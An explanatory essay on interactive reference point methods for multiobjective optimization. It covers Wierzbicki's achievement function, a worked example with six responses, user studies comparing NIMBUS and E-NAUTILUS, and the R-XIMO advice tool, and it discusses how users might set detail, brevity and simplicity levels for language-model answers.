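A user who can't tell in advance which levels are attainable can find out by asking for some. In an interactive reference point method, the user states a level for each attribute, and the system returns the efficient response with the highest value of the achievement function. The user then accepts the response or changes the levels. Wierzbicki suggested that the system should report the requested levels and the best levels it could reach before asking the user to make this choice. The system can also show several responses in each round by varying the achievement function slightly.

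Wierzbicki does not expect users to be consistent in the early rounds, because those rounds are for learning. He thinks inconsistency helps people learn, and that the right choice may become obvious if they put off choosing for long enough.

### Three rounds with six responses

With three attributes, a user who wants more of one has to decide which of the other two to give up. Suppose a prompt has six possible responses, scored for detail, brevity and simplicity:

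| Response | Detail | Brevity | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| F | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| G | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| H | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| J | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| K | 2 | 7 | 9 |

All six are efficient. The user first asks for 8 on everything, and the system applies the prototype achievement function with ε = 0.01.

| Round | Levels requested | Response returned | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8, 8, 8) | H (5, 6, 6) | 3, on detail |
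| 2 | (9, 8, 8) | H (5, 6, 6) | 4, on detail |
| 3 | (9, 6, 8) | F (7, 3, 6) | 3, on brevity |

After the first round, the user wants more detail and raises the target for it to 9, but gets H again. Even a target of 10 would return H, because every response with more detail falls at least 5 points short of the target for brevity or simplicity. In the third round, the user lowers the target for brevity to 6 and gets F, which has 2 more points of detail than H and 3 fewer of brevity. Lowering the target for simplicity to 6 instead would have returned G, which has only 1 more point of detail than H, 1 fewer of brevity and 3 fewer of simplicity.

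Revisions can also have no effect when the attainable set is continuous. Luque, Lopez-Agudo and Marcenaro-Gutierrez (2014), in *Equivalent reference points in Multiobjective Programming*, proved that a whole set of reference points leads to the same solution if the function has no ε term. In the example, a user who asks for 8 points of detail and raises the other two levels from 8 to 9 still gets H. Luque and colleagues suggest that a system could show users some of these equivalent requests before asking for new levels.

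### Do people think in goals?

Wierzbicki's argument for using levels rests partly on a claim about psychology. He says that nobody in a supermarket thinks about maximising a utility function, although economists often describe shoppers that way. He goes there knowing that he needs milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and if he has enough money he might add a toy and a gardening tool. He reports thinking in much the same way when working as a science manager.

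This claim rests on one person's introspection, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. His example may also involve a trade-off, because his goals don't determine which to buy if he can afford only the toy or the tool. A direct test would be to give the same problem to people who set levels and people who set weights, then compare their choices and effort.

Even people who think in goals may not know which goals are realistic. In one of Wierzbicki's examples, an engineer designed a gear unit with a mathematical model of its dimensions and stresses. Arbitrary target levels were impossible to meet, but levels based on an experienced designer's data were almost fully met. Further optimisation then found designs that improved on those levels.

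### Students who tried three methods

An experiment at the University of Málaga compared reference points with two other ways of guiding a search. The participants were 164 students of economics and business, with an average age of 19. They had to balance economic, social and environmental objectives, and each student used one method:

- **Reference points (56 students):** in each round, the student named a level for each objective and saw four efficient solutions.
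- **NIMBUS (44 students):** the student looked at an efficient solution and specified which objectives should improve, which could stay the same and which could get worse, adding levels for some of them.
- **E-NAUTILUS (64 students):** the student began with a poor solution and repeatedly chose between points that improved every objective at once, without naming levels.

The first row of the table is an average rating from 1 to 7.

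| Measure | Reference points | NIMBUS | E-NAUTILUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with own performance | 4.79 | 5.49 | 5.21 |
| Stopped after finding a satisfactory solution | 71% | 91% | 78% |
| Described the result as similar to what they had imagined | 13% | 39% | 41% |
| Restarted from the beginning | 18% | 43% | 9% |
| Average time, including the questionnaire | 13.5 minutes | 14.1 minutes | 16.1 minutes |

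Reference points did worst on the first three measures. They also required more effort than E-NAUTILUS (average ratings of 4.60 and 3.84). However, they were the quickest method, and NIMBUS caused the most frustration. Students in all three groups found it easy to state their preferences, so the hard part of using reference points was probably working out which levels would lead to a better solution. One student who gave up complained of being unable to change the results, much like the user in round 2.

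These results are weaker evidence against levels than they may seem, because NIMBUS uses levels too. The main difference is that NIMBUS accepts a request only if the user lets at least one objective get worse. It would have rejected the request in round 2 until the user decided what to give up. The similarity figure may also be low because students who had just named ambitious levels could easily see how far short the results fell.

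The researchers did not compare the solutions that the students chose, so nobody knows whether any method led to better decisions. Each group also had its own session, and differences between the groups could have affected the ratings. In a smaller earlier experiment, each participant used both reference points and NIMBUS, and the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant. Neither experiment compared reference points with weights, which is the comparison that matters most here, so that part of Wierzbicki's hypothesis remains untested.

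Studies with people are expensive, which is partly why there are so few. Chen, Miettinen and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing reference point based interactive multiobjective optimization methods*, used an artificial decision maker instead. This kind of simulation can compare how well methods search, but not how tiring or confusing people find them.

### The influence of the starting point

Interactive methods may also be vulnerable to anchoring, in which the starting point of a decision influences where it ends. *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (1997) tested this on a problem with three objectives, using a free search and the Zionts–Wallenius method, which proposes trade-offs and infers weights from the user's answers. The starting point influenced people who used the Zionts–Wallenius method, but its effect was not significant in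 the free search.

This suggests that the structure of a method affects anchoring, although a non-significant effect could still be real. Tests of level controls should therefore vary the first response users see. If people who start with E tend to accept long answers and people who start with J tend to accept short ones, the final levels partly reflect the starting point.

### Advice on which level to relax

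*Towards explainable interactive multiobjective optimization* (Misitano, Afsar and colleagues, 2022) presents R-XIMO, a tool that helps users avoid the fruitless revision in round 2. The user names the objective to improve, and R-XIMO suggests raising its target level and relaxing the level of another objective. It is designed to work with any reference point method that returns a single solution.

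R-XIMO uses Shapley values to choose which requested level to relax. Shapley values come from game theory and divide a group's result among its members. Here, the members are the requested levels, and the result is the score on the objective the user wants to improve. R-XIMO replaces some requested levels with levels from known efficient solutions, reruns the method, and measures how much restoring each requested level changes the score on average. It chooses the level that lowers the score most when restored.

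For the request (9, 8, 8) in round 2, the calculation is small enough to do exactly. Replacing all three levels with those of each efficient response in turn gives an average detail score of 5.33, while the actual request gives 5. The difference of −0.33 divides as follows:

| Requested level | Effect on detail |
|---|---|
| Detail 9 | +1.42 |
| Brevity 8 | −1.00 |
| Simplicity 8 | −0.75 |

R-XIMO would therefore suggest asking for more detail and less brevity. A request for (10, 7, 8) follows this advice and returns F.

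Misitano and colleagues tested the advice in simulations of a river pollution problem with five objectives and a car design problem with three. They started from random reference points and ran 200 trials for each objective in each setting. The table shows results for Wierzbicki's achievement function when each changed level moved by 20% of its range. "Improved" is the share of trials in which the chosen objective improved, and the gain is the median change in its value.

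| Change to the levels | River: improved | River: gain | Car: improved | Car: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the chosen level and relax the suggested one | 86.5% | 13.8% | 85.0% | 8.1% |
| Raise the chosen level only | 81.5% | 4.8% | 81.5% | 5.9% |
| Raise the chosen level and relax a different one | 75.1% | 4.8% | 83.2% | 7.6% |
| Relax the suggested level only | 71.9% | 2.0% | 66.3% | 1.2% |

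Raising only the chosen level worked almost as often as following R-XIMO's advice, but the gain was smaller. On the river problem, it also mattered which other level was relaxed. On the car problem, relaxing the wrong level did nearly as well as relaxing the one R-XIMO chose, so its choice added little. The advice is probably most useful when there are many attributes, which is also when users are least able to work out the trade-offs themselves. The tests did not measure how much the other objectives lost, so a large gain could come with losses that the user would not accept.

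A forestry expert also used R-XIMO to plan the management of a Finnish forest, balancing income, stored carbon and wildlife habitat. The first solution exceeded all three of his targets, but he wanted better habitat. R-XIMO suggested raising the habitat target and lowering the carbon target. He lowered only the carbon target, and habitat and income improved. He then asked how to raise income, but rejected the advice to give up more carbon. Instead, he asked for more carbon, lowered the income target as R-XIMO suggested, and accepted the next solution.

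He liked the suggestions and thought they had saved him some rounds, since he would normally change levels at random. But he ignored the accompanying explanations because they were too long, and he did not always understand why R-XIMO had picked a particular objective. This evidence comes from one person who already knew the procedure, and he did not solve the same problem without the advice for comparison. *Towards Explainable Interactive Multiobjective Optimization*, a set of conference slides by Misitano, Afsar and colleagues (2025), still lists better explanations and ways to measure their usefulness as open problems.

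XLEMOO helps users revise a reference point by describing what good solutions have in common. In DESDEO's *How to use the XLEMOO method as an interactive optimization method*, the user gives a reference point for a car design and receives a group of solutions, along with rules that limit the thickness of certain parts, which the user can study before revising the levels. A version for text might report that the responses closest to the request all had fewer than 200 words and no worked example, which could be easier to act on than a table of scores.

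### Turning ordinary words into levels

Most people who want a different answer from a language model ask for it in words, such as "a bit more detail, but keep it simple". Ceyhan's *ParetoChat* takes ordinary sentences as input, but they usually leave out some of the information a reference point needs.

Suppose a user makes that request after receiving H, and the system interprets "a bit more" as 2 points. The request does not mention brevity, so the system has to decide what the omission means:

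| Interpretation | Reference point | Response returned |
|---|---|---|
| Keep brevity at its current level | (7, 6, 6) | H, unchanged |
| Let brevity fall as far as necessary | (7, 1, 6) | F |

The user presumably wants F, since it adds detail without losing simplicity. But someone reading on a phone might have assumed the answer would stay short. The system could show its interpretation of the request, for example by stating that the new answer may be longer, and let the user correct it.

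Words of degree cause another problem, because people may differ in what they mean by "a bit", as did the models Zhou and colleagues tested. Comparing two finished answers avoids both problems, because the user can choose between H and F without knowing their scores. The system could then use the choice to set the next reference point.

### From planning problems to chat

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study in which people set attribute levels for a language model, read the answers and revised the levels. Participants in the UC-MOA study only compared finished answers. The best evidence on how people set and revise levels therefore comes from planning and engineering problems, and only some of it is likely to apply to chat.

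The results about the method itself carry over most directly. If a system ranks responses with an achievement function, some revisions will change nothing and relaxing one level may help more than relaxing another, whether the user is designing a gear unit or asking for a summary. These effects are harder to see if the model generates new responses in every round, because an answer can change by chance even when the levels stay the same. Ranking the same pool of responses each time avoids this problem and the need to generate more.

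The ratings of effort and satisfaction are less likely to apply to chat users. The Málaga students attended a briefing two weeks in advance, watched a tutorial and spent about a quarter of an hour on one problem, while a chat user may spend seconds on a request. Time pressure could also make anchoring worse, since Misitano and colleagues mention lack of time as a common reason for it in interactive methods. But chat users can read the answer itself and ask for a shorter one if it is too long, while the students had to judge a plan by three numbers.

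Levels may be more practical for people who set them once and use them many times, such as a company choosing how detailed and how cautious its customer support answers should be. The company could justify revising the levels several times and testing them on typical questions. Wierzbicki designed his methods for analysts and engineers, and such a company would be more like them than a person asking a single question is.
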